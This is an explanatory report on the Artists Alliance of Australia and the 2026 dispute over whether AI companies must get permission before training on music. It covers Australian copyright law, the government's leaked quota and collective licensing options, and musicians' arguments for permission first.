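# The Artists Alliance of Australia and the dispute over AI and music copyright

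## The Artists Alliance of Australia and the copyright law it defends

The Artists Alliance of Australia is an organisation of musicians that wants artificial intelligence (AI) companies to get permission before training models on music. Its founders are Kristy Lee Peters, an electronic musician who performs as KLP, and Holly Rankin, a singer-songwriter who performs as Jack River. It launched on 29 October 2026 with more than 150 musicians, according to *150+ Musicians Unite Against AI* (15 November 2026), an article on Shouts, a blog about music and activism.

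Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers by running it over a large collection of works, which normally requires copying them. Under Australian law, the right to copy a work belongs to its copyright owner. In September 2026, about six weeks before the launch, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on leaked government consultation papers. Under the proposals in them, companies might be free to train on any work whose owner had not opted out. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of creators' and media organisations that opposes the changes, said the government had released no legislative text as of 2 November.

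### Who has joined, and what for

Shouts names eight supporters: Tina Arena, Troy Cassar-Daley, Kate Ceberano, Paul Dempsey, DOBBY, Bernard Fanning, G Flip and Thelma Plum. Most are well-known performers with long careers, though the founding group also includes independent musicians with much smaller audiences. The alliance describes itself as created by artists for artists, and its stated mission is to represent, connect, support and advocate for Australian musicians. This mission is broader than AI, and the alliance seems to be a general representative body whose first campaign is about copyright.

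Shouts does not give the organisation's legal form, funding sources or membership rules, and it uses "joined" and "supporters" for what seem to be the same people. The figure of 150 could therefore count members or people who only signed in support. This affects how much weight to give the figure, because signatories, unlike voting members, usually cannot change an organisation's position.

The founders settled on their position before they formed the organisation. Jenke (2026) reported in *Aussie Musicians Descend Upon Canberra To Call For Strengthened Copyright Law* that both went to Parliament House on 1 July 2026. Rankin wrote afterwards that AI companies wanting Australian content "have to ask for permission first", and that the government should keep the existing copyright framework. Peters called for companies to ask permission, give credit and pay.

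Representatives of ARIA, the record industry's trade association, and APRA AMCOS also joined the visit. APRA AMCOS is a collecting society, which means it licenses the works of many songwriters, composers and music publishers together, in Australia and New Zealand, and shares out the money. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) reported that APRA AMCOS led the campaign and that its open letter had more than 7,000 signatures. APRA AMCOS (2026) listed Peters, as KLP, among its members who attended.

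This evidence shows that the alliance began in close agreement with the established music bodies, which said in July that the Copyright Act works and needs no change. It does not show that APRA AMCOS funds or directs the alliance. The music bodies also represent businesses, with APRA AMCOS representing publishers and ARIA representing record companies. An organisation of artists alone could one day disagree with them, for example on how to divide a licence fee between a label and a singer. The alliance has no visible disagreement about permission with the music bodies or with the 36 screen, media and literature organisations behind Not AI's to Take, a separate campaign. That campaign launched on 18 November with the demand for "Permission first and agreed payment" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Not AI’s to Take*).

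The alliance mainly asks the government to leave the law as it is. Whether this makes sense for a given musician depends first on who owns which rights, and then on what the law protects.

### Two copyrights in one track

A recorded track normally carries two main copyrights, one in the musical work (the composition) and one in the sound recording (a particular recorded performance). The lyrics have their own copyright as a literary work, but the same people usually own and license the lyrics and the composition. Copyright doesn't require registration, and it exists in a song once somebody has written the song down or recorded it.

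When one person writes a song and another sings it, the writer is the first owner of the musical work. If the writer signs with a music publisher, the publisher receives the copyright or an exclusive licence over it, looks for people who want to use the song, collects the money and keeps a share. The writer will probably also join APRA AMCOS, where APRA handles the rights for public performance, broadcast and streaming, and AMCOS handles the right to make copies.

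Next, a singer records the song for a record label. The label pays for the studio and the marketing, and the contract gives it either the copyright in the sound recording or long-term control over that copyright. Since 2005 the Copyright Act has by default given performers a share of the copyright in recordings of their performances, but a recording contract normally transfers that share to the label. The singer is entitled to royalties but may own no copyright in either the musical work or the recording. If a second singer covers the song, the cover is a new sound recording with its own owner, but it uses the same musical work.

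Anyone who wants to copy the first track for a purpose the law does not exempt needs permission from both the label and the publisher or writer.

Many musicians fill several of these roles at once. An artist who writes the songs, pays for the recording and releases it without a label may hold all the rights, unlike a singer on a standard label contract, and can answer an AI company without consulting anyone else. Mark Seymour, the singer of Hunters & Collectors, described himself in Canberra as being in roughly this position. Jenke quoted him as saying that the work he had written and recorded was "essentially owned by me".

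The law complicates the alliance's slogan because it requires permission from the copyright owner, who is often not the musician. A label that owns a recording can license it for AI training over the performer's objections, unless the contract gives the performer a veto. Keeping the present law would protect the choice of musicians who have kept their rights, but for other musicians it would protect the choice of a company whose interests only partly overlap with theirs.

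Peters's second demand is for credit, which Australian law treats as a moral right. Authors and performers have a personal right to be named on their work, and they keep it even after they sell the copyright.

### Where training makes copies

A music model produces audio, usually from a written description. Building one involves copying at several stages, and the legal position varies between them.

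1. Collection. The developer gathers audio files, either by downloading them from the internet or by taking delivery from a licensor. Every file that lands on the developer's drives is a new copy of the sound recording and, because the song is audible in it, of the musical work as well.

2. Preparation. Software converts the files to a common format, removes duplicates, cuts the music into short clips and attaches descriptions such as genre or tempo. Many systems then compress each clip into a string of numerical codes, from which a decoder can rebuild something very close to the original sound. These are further copies. For musical works the Act counts any form of storage, visible or not, so it makes no difference that a person looking at the codes would see only numbers.

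3. Training. The computer loads batches of clips into the memory of its processors. The model tries to predict what comes next in a clip, or to restore a clip to which the program has added noise. The program compares the attempt with the real clip, measures the error and shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this an enormous number of times. The copies in processor memory are short-lived.

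4. The finished model. What remains is a file of numbers, called weights. It does not contain a folder of songs, and the developer could delete the whole training collection without affecting it. But models sometimes memorise. Given the right prompt, they can put out passages that closely match a work in the training data, particularly one that appeared there many times.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights are themselves a copy of the works used in training. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used in its training. A week later, in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA against OpenAI, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics memorised in a language model were copies inside it. Both were first-instance rulings under foreign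 law, so neither settles the matter for Australia. Collecting and preparing training data also involves ordinary copying, which raises the copyright question whatever a court decides about the weights.

Language models, which produce text, are trained through the same steps. The developer collects web pages and books, software splits them into word fragments called tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token. If the web pages include lyrics, the developer has copied the songwriter's words but no sound recording, so a songwriter or publisher may have a complaint against a chatbot company when the record label has none.

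### Why Australian law is read as requiring permission

The Copyright Act 1968 gives the owner of a musical work the exclusive right to reproduce it, and the owner of a sound recording the exclusive right to copy it. Anyone who copies all or a substantial part of either in Australia without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Training collections consist largely of whole tracks, so whether copying them there without a licence is infringement depends almost entirely on the exceptions.

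The most important of them go by the name of fair dealing. They cover a short list of purposes:

- research or study
- criticism or review
- parody or satire
- reporting the news
- legal advice and court proceedings
- access for people with a disability

A use must have a purpose on the list, and it must also be fair. A use with any other purpose does not qualify, however harmless or beneficial it may be.

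The American fair use doctrine, by contrast, has no closed list of purposes. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work, and it can approve a kind of use that legislators never considered. A developer in the United States can therefore argue that training should count as fair use partly because it turns songs into something quite different. In Australia, that argument can help a developer only if training first fits one of the listed purposes.

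The fair dealing exception for research or study is the obvious candidate, but a 1990 case makes it difficult to rely on. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, a press-clipping company had copied newspaper articles for paying clients, some of whom wanted them for research. The Federal Court held that the relevant purpose was the company's own, which was to supply copies for a fee. A company that copies songs to build a commercial music generator looks more like the clipping service than like a student. A developer could reply that machine learning is itself a field of research and that each training run is an experiment. This argument has some force for a university group that never releases its model, but much less for a company that sells subscriptions.

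A developer who met that requirement would still have to show that the copying was fair. For research or study, the factors in the Act include how much of the work the user copied, whether the user could have obtained it within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, and how the copying affects the market for the work. Training usually copies the entire track, and most recorded music is on sale. If owners also sell licences for training, unlicensed copying directly harms that market.

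Another exception allows temporary copies that are a necessary part of the technical process of using a work. It might cover the short-lived copies in processor memory, but it would not cover a stored training collection. It also does not apply if the developer started from an infringing copy.

Australia has no text and data mining exception, which would let people copy protected works for computer analysis, including AI training, without the owner's permission. Jenke and O'Sullivan both note that the government ruled one out in October 2025. Technology companies wanted this exception, which mildly supports the usual reading of the Act, because companies confident that they could already train lawfully in Australia would have had less need for it. But they might also have wanted a clear rule to avoid lawsuits.

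Under the usual reading of the Act, anyone training a model on protected music in Australia needs permission. That reading is based on the Act's wording and on older cases about other kinds of copying. Seymour gave the same account of the law in Canberra. The Act's main limit is that it covers only what people do in Australia. The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026) reports Paul Dempsey's statement that his band Something for Kate found its entire catalogue already "scraped" in the United States. American law determines whether that copying was lawful.

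### Permission, refusal and price

Several different arrangements could govern AI training, and people on both sides sometimes run them together. These are the main ones:

- Permission first, also called opt-in: nobody may use a work for training until its owner has agreed. An owner who does nothing has refused.
- Opt-out: anyone may use a work for training unless its owner has taken a set step to refuse, such as adding the work to a register or putting a machine-readable instruction on a website. An owner who does nothing has agreed.
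- Voluntary licence: permission that the owner is free to give or withhold, at a price that the two sides negotiate. The owner can deal directly with the AI company or authorise a collecting society to do it.
- Statutory licence: permission that the law itself grants to everyone who pays. The price comes from an agreement or from a tribunal, and the owner cannot refuse.
- Extended collective licensing: a collecting society makes a deal for its members, and the law extends that deal to creators who never joined. Those creators can usually opt out.

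Permission first and opt-out are default rules that determine what happens when an owner stays silent. The default matters a great deal in music, where many owners are individuals with no legal department and some are hard to find. The licences turn permission into a contract and a payment. Permission first suits voluntary licences because an owner who can refuse can also set a price. An opt-out rule can leave room for voluntary licences too, but only for owners who have opted out.

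The existing copyright law that the alliance defends does not give owners a veto over every use. Once a song has been released on record in Australia with its owner's consent, other artists can record and sell their own versions without the songwriter's permission, under a statutory licence, if they meet certain conditions and pay a royalty. A supporter of statutory licensing for AI could cite cover versions as a precedent. A songwriter could answer that a cover carries the song's name and earns the songwriter money, while a model trained on the song may produce music that competes with it and earns the songwriter nothing further.

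The founders' statements fairly clearly rule out an opt-out, under which nobody has to "ask us", as Peters put it, and a statutory licence, under which asking would be pointless. Extended collective licensing is harder to classify, because a society's agreement is a form of consent for songwriters who have joined and authorised it to license AI training, but works as an opt-out for those who never joined.

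The distinction matters in practice because the options circulating in Canberra were mostly of the mixed kind. In early November, the Digital Creators Coalition understood that the government was considering statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. Two weeks earlier, News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade association writing to the prime minister with other rights holders, had described reports of a legal safe harbour for AI developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. Both letters came from opponents, who had no bill to work from. If their descriptions are right, some musicians would be paid under every option, and some would have no chance to refuse before the copying began.

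## What the Australian government has promised and proposed

Within a year, the Australian government refused AI companies an exception to copyright, promised artists control over AI training, and consulted confidentially on two schemes that would let companies train on work without the owners' agreement. Critics call this a reversal, which ministers deny. The disagreement depends largely on what each side means by "exception" and "control".

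### The exception that the government ruled out

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report on data and digital technology in August 2025. The report raised two possible changes to copyright law, according to *Copyright and AI*, an account of the debate by the law firm MinterEllison. One was to make licensing easier, for example through collecting societies. The other was a new fair dealing exception covering text and data mining.

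An exception of this kind would have added AI training to the closed list of permitted purposes. Companies would have paid copyright owners nothing, and owners could not have refused to let their work be used. Companies would still have faced some legal risk, because a court could have found a particular act of copying unfair.

Stephen King, the commissioner responsible for the inquiry, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the report was about productivity gains from AI, and that the Commission had picked copyright as a case study in checking existing laws for gaps. The Australian Law Reform Commission had already considered a text and data mining exception in 2013 and recommended a general fair use exception instead, which no government adopted.

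On 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out. Rowland, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, described it as a rule under which AI developers could use Australian works "for free and without permission". Rowland then put three matters to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum in which the government consults creators, technology companies and others:

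1. Licensing: whether the Copyright Act should contain a new paid collective licensing framework for AI, or whether licensing should stay voluntary.
2. AI outputs: how copyright should apply to material that people generate with AI.
3. Enforcement: whether a small claims forum should handle lower-value infringement cases.

Rowland had rejected training that was both free and without permission. This left room for a scheme in which companies paid a collecting society without asking individual songwriters for permission. A consultation paper, which the law firm Thomson Geer (2025) reviewed that November, invited comment on the options. By July 2026 the government was considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing, according to *No free pass for AI*, a summary by the law firm Hamilton Locke.

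Rowland's public statements were firmer about ruling out an exception than about an owner's right to refuse AI use. Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants* reported that she told ABC radio, "We will not be entertaining a text and data mining exception". In an interview published by the Attorney-General's Department, the host asked whether authors who wanted no AI use of their books would have a way to stop it. Rowland replied that the Copyright Act offered "avenues" for this but that there was "a lot of conjecture" about whether the law was clear enough, without promising that owners would keep a right to refuse.

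The Productivity Commission dropped its own idea in December 2025, after fierce opposition from the creative industries. Its final report advised the government to wait three years before deciding whether to set up an independent review of copyright and AI.

For some months the government kept to the position it took in October. AdNews' *Creative and media sectors take AI licensing fight to Canberra* (2026) reports that Rowland repeated it in March 2026, when creative and media organisations gathered at Parliament House shortly after the United Kingdom had backed away from a similar exception. The government gave the same assurance in its response to a Senate inquiry on AI, and also aimed to find "solutions to encourage innovation while protecting and supporting Australian creators", according to *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), a summary by Copyright Agency, the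 collecting society for authors and publishers.

### The Prime Minister's promise of control

By June 2026 at least one outside organisation had put a proposal to the government that linked copyright to data centres. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released an email of 1 June in which the sender called the proposal "the opposite of a text-and-data mining exemption". The sender, whom the released copy does not identify, argued that an exemption gives AI companies a free pass, while the proposal would make them pay for access to the Australian market.

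Later that month, somebody tipped off the office of independent senator David Pocock about an industry push for a copyright carve-out. In return, companies would reportedly invest at least $50 billion in data centres and pay into a fund for creators, according to Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*. Pocock called it the "ultimate dirty deal". Ministers rejected that description, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. The email and the tip may concern the same proposal, but the published part of the email is too short to establish this.

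On 15 July, at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the government's strongest promise to artists. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that writers, musicians, artists and journalists "must retain ownership and control of their work", and that Australian law would spell this out. He said no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over "the price and value of their work", and he called anything less "theft".

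The speech did not use the word "permission". "Control" can mean that a company must ask before it copies a song, or only that the owner has some way to remove the song. The reference to price favours the first meaning, because a seller who controls the price normally sets it before the buyer takes the goods. Many musicians would reasonably have understood the speech as a promise that companies would have to ask first.

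Lawyers interpreted Albanese's speech differently. Hamilton Locke concluded that the government had ruled out any exemption for training AI without permission, which goes slightly further than what Albanese said. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), published two days after the speech, described copyright reform as unresolved. The later consultation supports Gilbert + Tobin's reading.

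Albanese also wanted more companies to develop AI in Australia, and on the same day he set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office's tasks are to "unlock AI training in Australia" and to design national AI standards with strong copyright protections. These tasks conflict unless the law changes, if AI companies are right that current copyright law makes training impractical. But if the companies could buy licences, the office could do both without any change to the Copyright Act.

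### The two options in "AI on Australian Terms"

On 15 September 2026 Pocock tabled documents in the Senate that contained screenshots of confidential consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options, neither of which the government had adopted. This report calls them the quota option and the collective option.

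The quota option would work roughly like this:

1. An AI company negotiates paid deals with rights holders of its choice.
2. Owners who don't want their work in training "digitally protect" it.
3. Once the company has made enough deals, it may train on any unprotected Australian material, including work by people it has never contacted.
4. The company owes nothing more for that material.

The slides don't say how large the quota would be or how long it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026). A company could probably meet a low quota by signing a few big publishers and record labels, which would leave the remaining owners with nothing to sell unless they had protected their work. A high quota would spread the money further, but a company that could choose among many sellers would still have some power to push prices down,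 because owners would know that anyone left out might get nothing.

The collective option would work through organisations:

1. An AI company makes deals with rights holder organisations and collecting societies.
2. Each deal gives access to a type of content, such as music or text, including work by people in that industry who never joined the organisation.
3. Owners who don't want their work in training digitally protect it, as under the quota option.
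4. A central administrator, or the societies themselves under extended collective licensing, shares out the money.

Published accounts differ on whether the government has proposed a central fund. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) presented the choice as a central fund for creators or a minimum number of deals, much as News/Media Alliance had done in October. Information Age described deals with societies and mentioned no fund. EconoTimes gave the most detail about money. In its account, which largely reconciles the others, a central administrator is one of two possible ways to distribute payments under the collective option, and the quota option involves no shared pool. It is unclear whether companies would pay into the pool at a fixed rate or at a price negotiated with the societies.

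The accounts do not define digital protection. News/Media Alliance expected it to mean registries or instructions in robots.txt, a file in which a website owner tells automated programs which pages to avoid. Musicians would have to use a tool of this kind under either option. Whether these tools work is a separate question.

### An independent songwriter under each set of rules

A hypothetical songwriter in Hobart has no publisher, record label or collecting society membership. The songwriter records a song at home and releases it online, and so owns both the musical work and the sound recording. An AI company wants to use the track to train a music model in a Melbourne data centre.

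| | Present law | Quota option | Collective option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The company has to ask the songwriter. | The songwriter has to protect the track to keep it out. | The company makes a deal with a society; the songwriter has to protect the track to keep it out. |
| Who gets the money? | The songwriter, at an agreed price, if there is a deal. | The rights holders whose deals make up the quota. | Members of the society and, in principle, non-members whose work the deal covers. |
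| What if the songwriter does nothing? | The company may not use the track. | The company may use it without paying, once it has met the quota. | The company may use it, and the songwriter may have a payment to claim. |

Under the present law, a songwriter who says nothing is treated as having refused permission, but earns no money. The company will probably never write to a little-known musician in Hobart, and it may train on other music or train in another country. If it copies the track in Melbourne anyway, the songwriter has to find out, gather evidence and sue, which could easily cost more than a licence would have earned. Rowland's idea of a small claims forum was meant to address this problem, and it would help under any of the three sets of rules.

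The quota option is the worst of the three for a songwriter who does not protect a track, because the company can use it while the licence fees go to other people. A songwriter who protects the track in time can still refuse its use or offer to sell a licence. But a company that has met its quota can use everything unprotected for free, so it will rarely need to license another song from an unknown musician.

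Under the collective option, this songwriter could earn money from a use that they would probably never sell under the present law. To collect it, the songwriter would have to be identifiable and the society would need the right details. Joining would help, and it is free for songwriters, according to APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). APRA AMCOS represents only musical works, though, so the AI company would need a separate deal for sound recordings, and the songwriter might have to claim from two organisations.

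A signed artist's song and recording may have different owners, and the writer might protect the song while the label leaves the recording unprotected. The published accounts of the slides do not cover this case. The sensible rule would let either owner keep the track out of training, because training on the recording also copies the song.

### The government's reasons

Hamilton Locke quotes Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, as saying of the present position, "It's a stalemate if there's not leadership from government". Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, says training in Australia is commercially difficult because it cannot efficiently find the many smaller rights holders and license their work. Creators have a right to refuse training in Australia but earn little from that right if companies train elsewhere.

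The government has a reasonable case for acting. Australian law cannot stop a company from copying an Australian song in the United States, and Albanese said in July that artists did not have enough control over AI training anywhere in the world. He also argued that Australia can set terms for AI companies because they need its land and energy, but only before they have built their data centres. On this view, if the government leaves copyright law unchanged, copyright holders keep a veto that companies can avoid by copying work overseas, and the government misses its best chance to bargain.

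The slides list compensation, control and "certainty for all stakeholders" among their key principles. The options seem intended to deliver all three. Companies would pay compensation, owners could withdraw their work, and developers that followed the rules would know that their training was lawful. The government's public consultation paper, *Getting it right* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026), covered both AI training and large data centres. EconoTimes reported that it set out aims of control and payment for creators but included a warning that heavy or unclear requirements could drive projects to other countries.

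The case is stronger for the collective option than for the quota option. The collective option would benefit songwriters whom no company would ever have contacted, if the money reaches them. The quota option is harder to justify because it would let a company use some songwriters' work for nothing once it had paid a large publisher for different songs. The government could answer that a quota leaves prices to the market and is simpler to run, but neither advantage helps the unpaid songwriters.

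### Whether this is the rejected exception

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan in the slides "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and said it was exactly what the government had claimed to rule out. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, accused the government of consulting secretly on how to appease large technology companies. Pocock told the Senate that the plan "flips the protection on copyright". A month later, News/Media Alliance similarly called the proposals a broad exception "in all but name".

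Labor, the governing party, replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. EconoTimes reported a fuller answer from Rowland on 29 September. According to that report, the government was considering a wide range of approaches, favoured voluntary licensing and was not pursuing a broad text and data mining exception. This could leave room for a narrower exception with conditions, but "broad" comes from the report's paraphrase, and Rowland may not have intended the distinction.

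In October 2025, Rowland said the rejected exception would have let companies use works free and without permission. The quota option would do the same for every unprotected work outside the quota deals, so Cash's criticism of it is largely right. It would still be an exception even with an opt-out, since European Union law has had a text and data mining exception with an opt-out since 2019. The collective option is different because companies would pay. It would still remove the need for individual permission, but it is closer to the paid collective framework that Rowland openly put to the reference group in 2025.

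Neither option fits the July speech well. Songwriters would control the use and price of a track only if they protected it. Under the collective option, a society or an administrator would settle the price for everyone who stayed in. The government can call this control only in the sense that songwriters would have a right to leave. In November, the Digital Creators Coalition quoted Prime Minister Albanese's words about theft back to him and complained that the government had changed course "with no material change of fact".

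There may also be a constitutional problem. Australasian Lawyer reported that Rod Sims, a former chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, said overseas rights holders might challenge either option. The Constitution allows the federal parliament to acquire property only "on just terms", and copyright is property. The quota option looks more vulnerable on this ground because it would allow use without payment. In 2012 the High Court rejected a similar claim by PPCA, the body that licenses recordings for broadcast, against a legal cap on radio royalties. But that cap had been in the Copyright Act from the start, while the new rules would reduce rights that musicians already hold.

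### When a bill might appear

Sources most often give early 2027 as the date for draft legislation, but they apply it to different things. In July Albanese said the government aimed to bring legislation for the AI standards to Parliament "early next year", and gave no separate date for copyright. Hamilton Locke gave early 2027 for draft legislation directly after describing the copyright consultation, so readers could easily take the date to cover both the standards and copyright.

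Other law firms disagree about whether the same bill will cover copyright. Lander & Rogers expected the AI standards to restrict the use of Australian copyright material for training. Maddocks treated the copyright consultation as a separate process that might lead to changes to the Copyright Act. The Office of AI's description of its work fits Lander & Rogers' view slightly better, because it places copyright protections within the standards, but the government could still write the detailed rules into a later bill.

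Public submissions on the September consultation paper closed on 9 October, and Rowland said that talks with stakeholders would continue. The proposals were still under consideration on 21 November, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). By then Anthropic had told a parliamentary committee, which reported later that month, that it understood the government to be considering a conditional approval "close to a form of statutory authorisation". This could be the quota option, in which meeting a condition gives a legal right to train, or a newer version of it. The government's target for the AI standards is early 2027, but it has announced no firm date for a change to copyright law.

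## The musicians' case for permission first

Musicians who want AI companies to ask first make several arguments, which don't all call for the same remedy. Some are about money, and a scheme that paid well could address those. Others are about the freedom to say no. The arguments became more personal in June 2026, when many Australian artists found their songs in collections that AI developers share.

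### The song datasets

In The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, the journalist Alex Reisner described four datasets that circulate among AI developers. Reisner found them by reading research papers and searching data-sharing sites. One lists about 12 million tracks, another about 9 million, and the other two more than 100,000 each. The magazine also published a search tool that any musician could use to look up a name.

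The two large datasets contain the Australian songs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Aussie music stars band together over AI concerns* (2026). LAION, a German non-profit, made the larger one. A research group called Sleeping AI made the other, which also includes lyrics from the website Genius. Darren Hayes, formerly of the duo Savage Garden, found his recordings from a 30-year career in the datasets.

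Three of the four datasets are lists of links to YouTube or Spotify and contain no audio, so developers need a separate tool to download the music. A song's presence on a list therefore shows that developers could easily have copied it, but not that any of them did. Google and Stability AI are the only companies known to have used any of the datasets, and both used the Free Music Archive, one of the two small collections. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* also reports that LAION released its list for research and warns against commercial use.

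APRA AMCOS, the collecting society for songwriters, made a stronger claim than The Atlantic. In *Songs from Midnight Oil, Cold Chisel, Sia & more stolen* (2026), its chief executive, Dean Ormston, said the society could show exactly what AI companies had "already taken". The statement also called the datasets "leaked", although LAION had published its dataset openly in November 2024.

A 2024 court filing by Suno, an American company that sells a music generator, contains better evidence of copying. Suno wrote that its training data included essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. If so, a well-known Australian song was probably among them, whether or not it appears in the four datasets. Musicians usually can't prove this for a particular song, because developers keep their training data secret.

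### A creator's right to refuse

The simplest argument is that people who make a song own it and should decide who may exploit it. Training a commercial model on the song exploits it, so the company needs the owner's agreement. ARIA's *Open letter*, which the music bodies issued in June, asked for the "right to say yes or no" and for payment when the answer is yes.

Some owners have reasons other than price for refusing. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), from 22 organisations, mentions damage to a brand and the loss of control over inappropriate uses. (IMPF is the global trade body for independent music publishers.) A songwriter who has always turned down gambling advertisements might also refuse AI training, because nobody knows in advance what a model's users will make with it.

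A common objection is that young guitarists learn from records without asking anyone, and that a model is learning too. Musicians can answer that a guitarist doesn't copy millions of recordings onto a server to build a product. This answer is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish an absolute veto. The law already allows some uses against an owner's wishes, including cover versions, and few musicians campaign against those. The argument is a good reason to make consent the normal rule and to expect anyone who wants an exception to justify it.

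### The power to bargain

The second argument is that owners can negotiate a good price only if they can refuse a deal. The Digital Creators Coalition wrote that exclusive rights let owners refuse when the two sides can't agree on terms, and that a right only to payment would remove that option.

Suppose a catalogue of songs is worth $100,000 to an AI company and its owner won't accept less than $40,000. If the owner can refuse, the two sides will agree on a price between those figures or make no deal. If the law instead lets the company use the catalogue for a fixed $30,000, the company has no reason to offer more, and the owner has to accept a price it would have rejected. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a price set by law is below the owner's minimum.

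Paul Dempsey, the singer of Something for Kate, told the news agency AAP that unlicensed training had made every contract of his career "useless", because it removed an artist's ability to negotiate fair terms.

The argument works much better for large catalogues than for single songs. If one songwriter refused, a company training a model on tens of millions of tracks could leave their work out and lose almost nothing. A major label or a collecting society can withhold enough music to matter. Individual musicians therefore get most of their bargaining power through organisations, and they benefit only if those organisations negotiate well and share the proceeds fairly.

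### What other businesses pay

Shops, broadcasters and streaming services pay for the music they use, and musicians see no reason to treat AI companies differently. The November campaign's website, *Protect Australian Creativity* (Not AI's to Take), makes this comparison near the top of its case. Ormston has also pointed out that APRA AMCOS licensed radio, television, streaming platforms and social media as each came along. In June, the heads of the two main music bodies complained that AI companies were asking for exemptions that no earlier technology had needed (Jenke, 2026, *ARIA, APRA AMCOS Heads Respond To Calls For Pro-AI Copyright Overhaul*).

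The Copyright Act gives Australian radio stations a statutory licence to broadcast published recordings without the label's consent, as long as they pay. A similar licence for cover versions dates from the early twentieth century. The radio precedent therefore supports requiring AI companies to pay much more than it supports requiring them to get permission. On-demand streaming is a better precedent for permission, since a service like Spotify can't offer a recording until its owner has agreed.

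### Competition from a model trained on the artist's work

The musicians object that companies use their work to build products that compete with them for the same jobs. Many commercial uses of a song help to sell it, or at least put the songwriter's name in front of listeners, but a music generator can produce a replacement for it.

The Atlantic gives examples of AI-generated tracks that obviously resemble existing songs, including a Suno track close to Michael Jackson's "Thriller". Suno told the magazine that it has safeguards, and one of its executives wrote that reproductions of training data "should not happen". A composer can also lose work to a generated track that doesn't resemble any particular song. Music Business Worldwide reports that the instrumental duo The American Dollar sued Suno in May 2026, alleging that the duo's licensing revenue had fallen by nearly 80%. *Australian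 screen composers protest AI's copyright dodging at Screen Music Awards* (Sue, 2026) reports that screen composers in Australia have been asked to recreate AI-generated tracks.

In April 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all new uploads. They accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged 85% of those streams fraudulent. Few people seem to be choosing generated songs over the artists they follow. Composers of background music are probably more exposed to competition from AI, because their customers often need something suitable and don't mind who wrote it.

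Refusing permission would not protect a composer from this competition unless many others also refused. A model trained on other people's music could still produce a cheap cue for a television drama. Owners acting together could do more, for example by licensing their music only to services that restrict what users may generate or download.

### Culture and First Nations songs

Some musicians object to machine-made music itself. Bernard Fanning, the former singer of Powderfinger, asked whether people wanted "robots telling our stories and synthesising our feelings". Mahalia Barnes said in Canberra that art was essentially about humanity. These are serious views about what music is for, but they don't especially support permission first, because AI companies could still produce machine-made music if every label sold them a licence.

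APRA AMCOS found that the datasets included music by the First Nations artists Yothu Yindi, Warumpi Band and William Barton, a didgeridoo player and composer, as well as by Māori artists from New Zealand. Leah Flanagan, who directs the society's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander programs, said many of the recordings carry cultural knowledge, language and connection to Country, and are subject to protocols as well as copyright. She said some of this material had never been available for commercial use "by anyone, on any terms".

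In such cases, a community may hold authority over a song that one person performed. Its protocols can determine who may sing or hear the song, and on what occasions. Training a model on the recording separates the sound from those rules. Hinewehi Mohi, who directs Māori membership at APRA AMCOS, said that once somebody has taken the music, its integrity "cannot truly be restored". This is a strong reason to ask permission before training, because a right to withdraw later would come too late.

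Copyright only partly protects these interests. It belongs to authors and makers of recordings, and it expires. A traditional song with no identifiable author may not be covered at all. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), the Federal Court held that an artist who painted his clan's sacred imagery owed duties to the clan, but the clan did not own the copyright. An outsider who recorded a ceremony decades ago may own the copyright in the sound recording, so an AI company could get that person's permission without the community knowing.

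Singer-songwriter Warren H. Williams described a similar problem at Parliament House. He said outsiders arrive with finished backing tracks, ask Aboriginal people to sing in their own language, "mix it, never come back" (APRA AMCOS, 2026). The singers agreed to perform, but someone else controls the recording and would still control it under a rule that requires only the copyright owner's permission.

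Flanagan therefore wants a response specific to Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, developed with the help of First Nations communities. Joanna Lawrence, a partner at the law firm Mills Oakley, also told Asia IP (*Music, creative groups in Australia issue open letter to gov’t on copyright*, 2026) that First Nations cultural property needs additional protection. Permission first is a better starting point for these artists than an opt-out, but they would need more protection than the current Copyright Act gives them.

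### What generous payment would settle

If a scheme paid every musician as much as a skilled negotiator could get, year after year, it would fully answer the fairness argument, because AI companies would be paying as other businesses do.

Most of the bargaining argument would disappear too, since the point of refusing a deal is usually to get a better price. But musicians who can't refuse would still depend on whoever sets the next rate, and the open letter's signatories objected to a fund that "a tech company can shut down" when it stops being useful. A statutory payment that only Parliament could change would be safer than a voluntary fund, though Parliament could still cut it.

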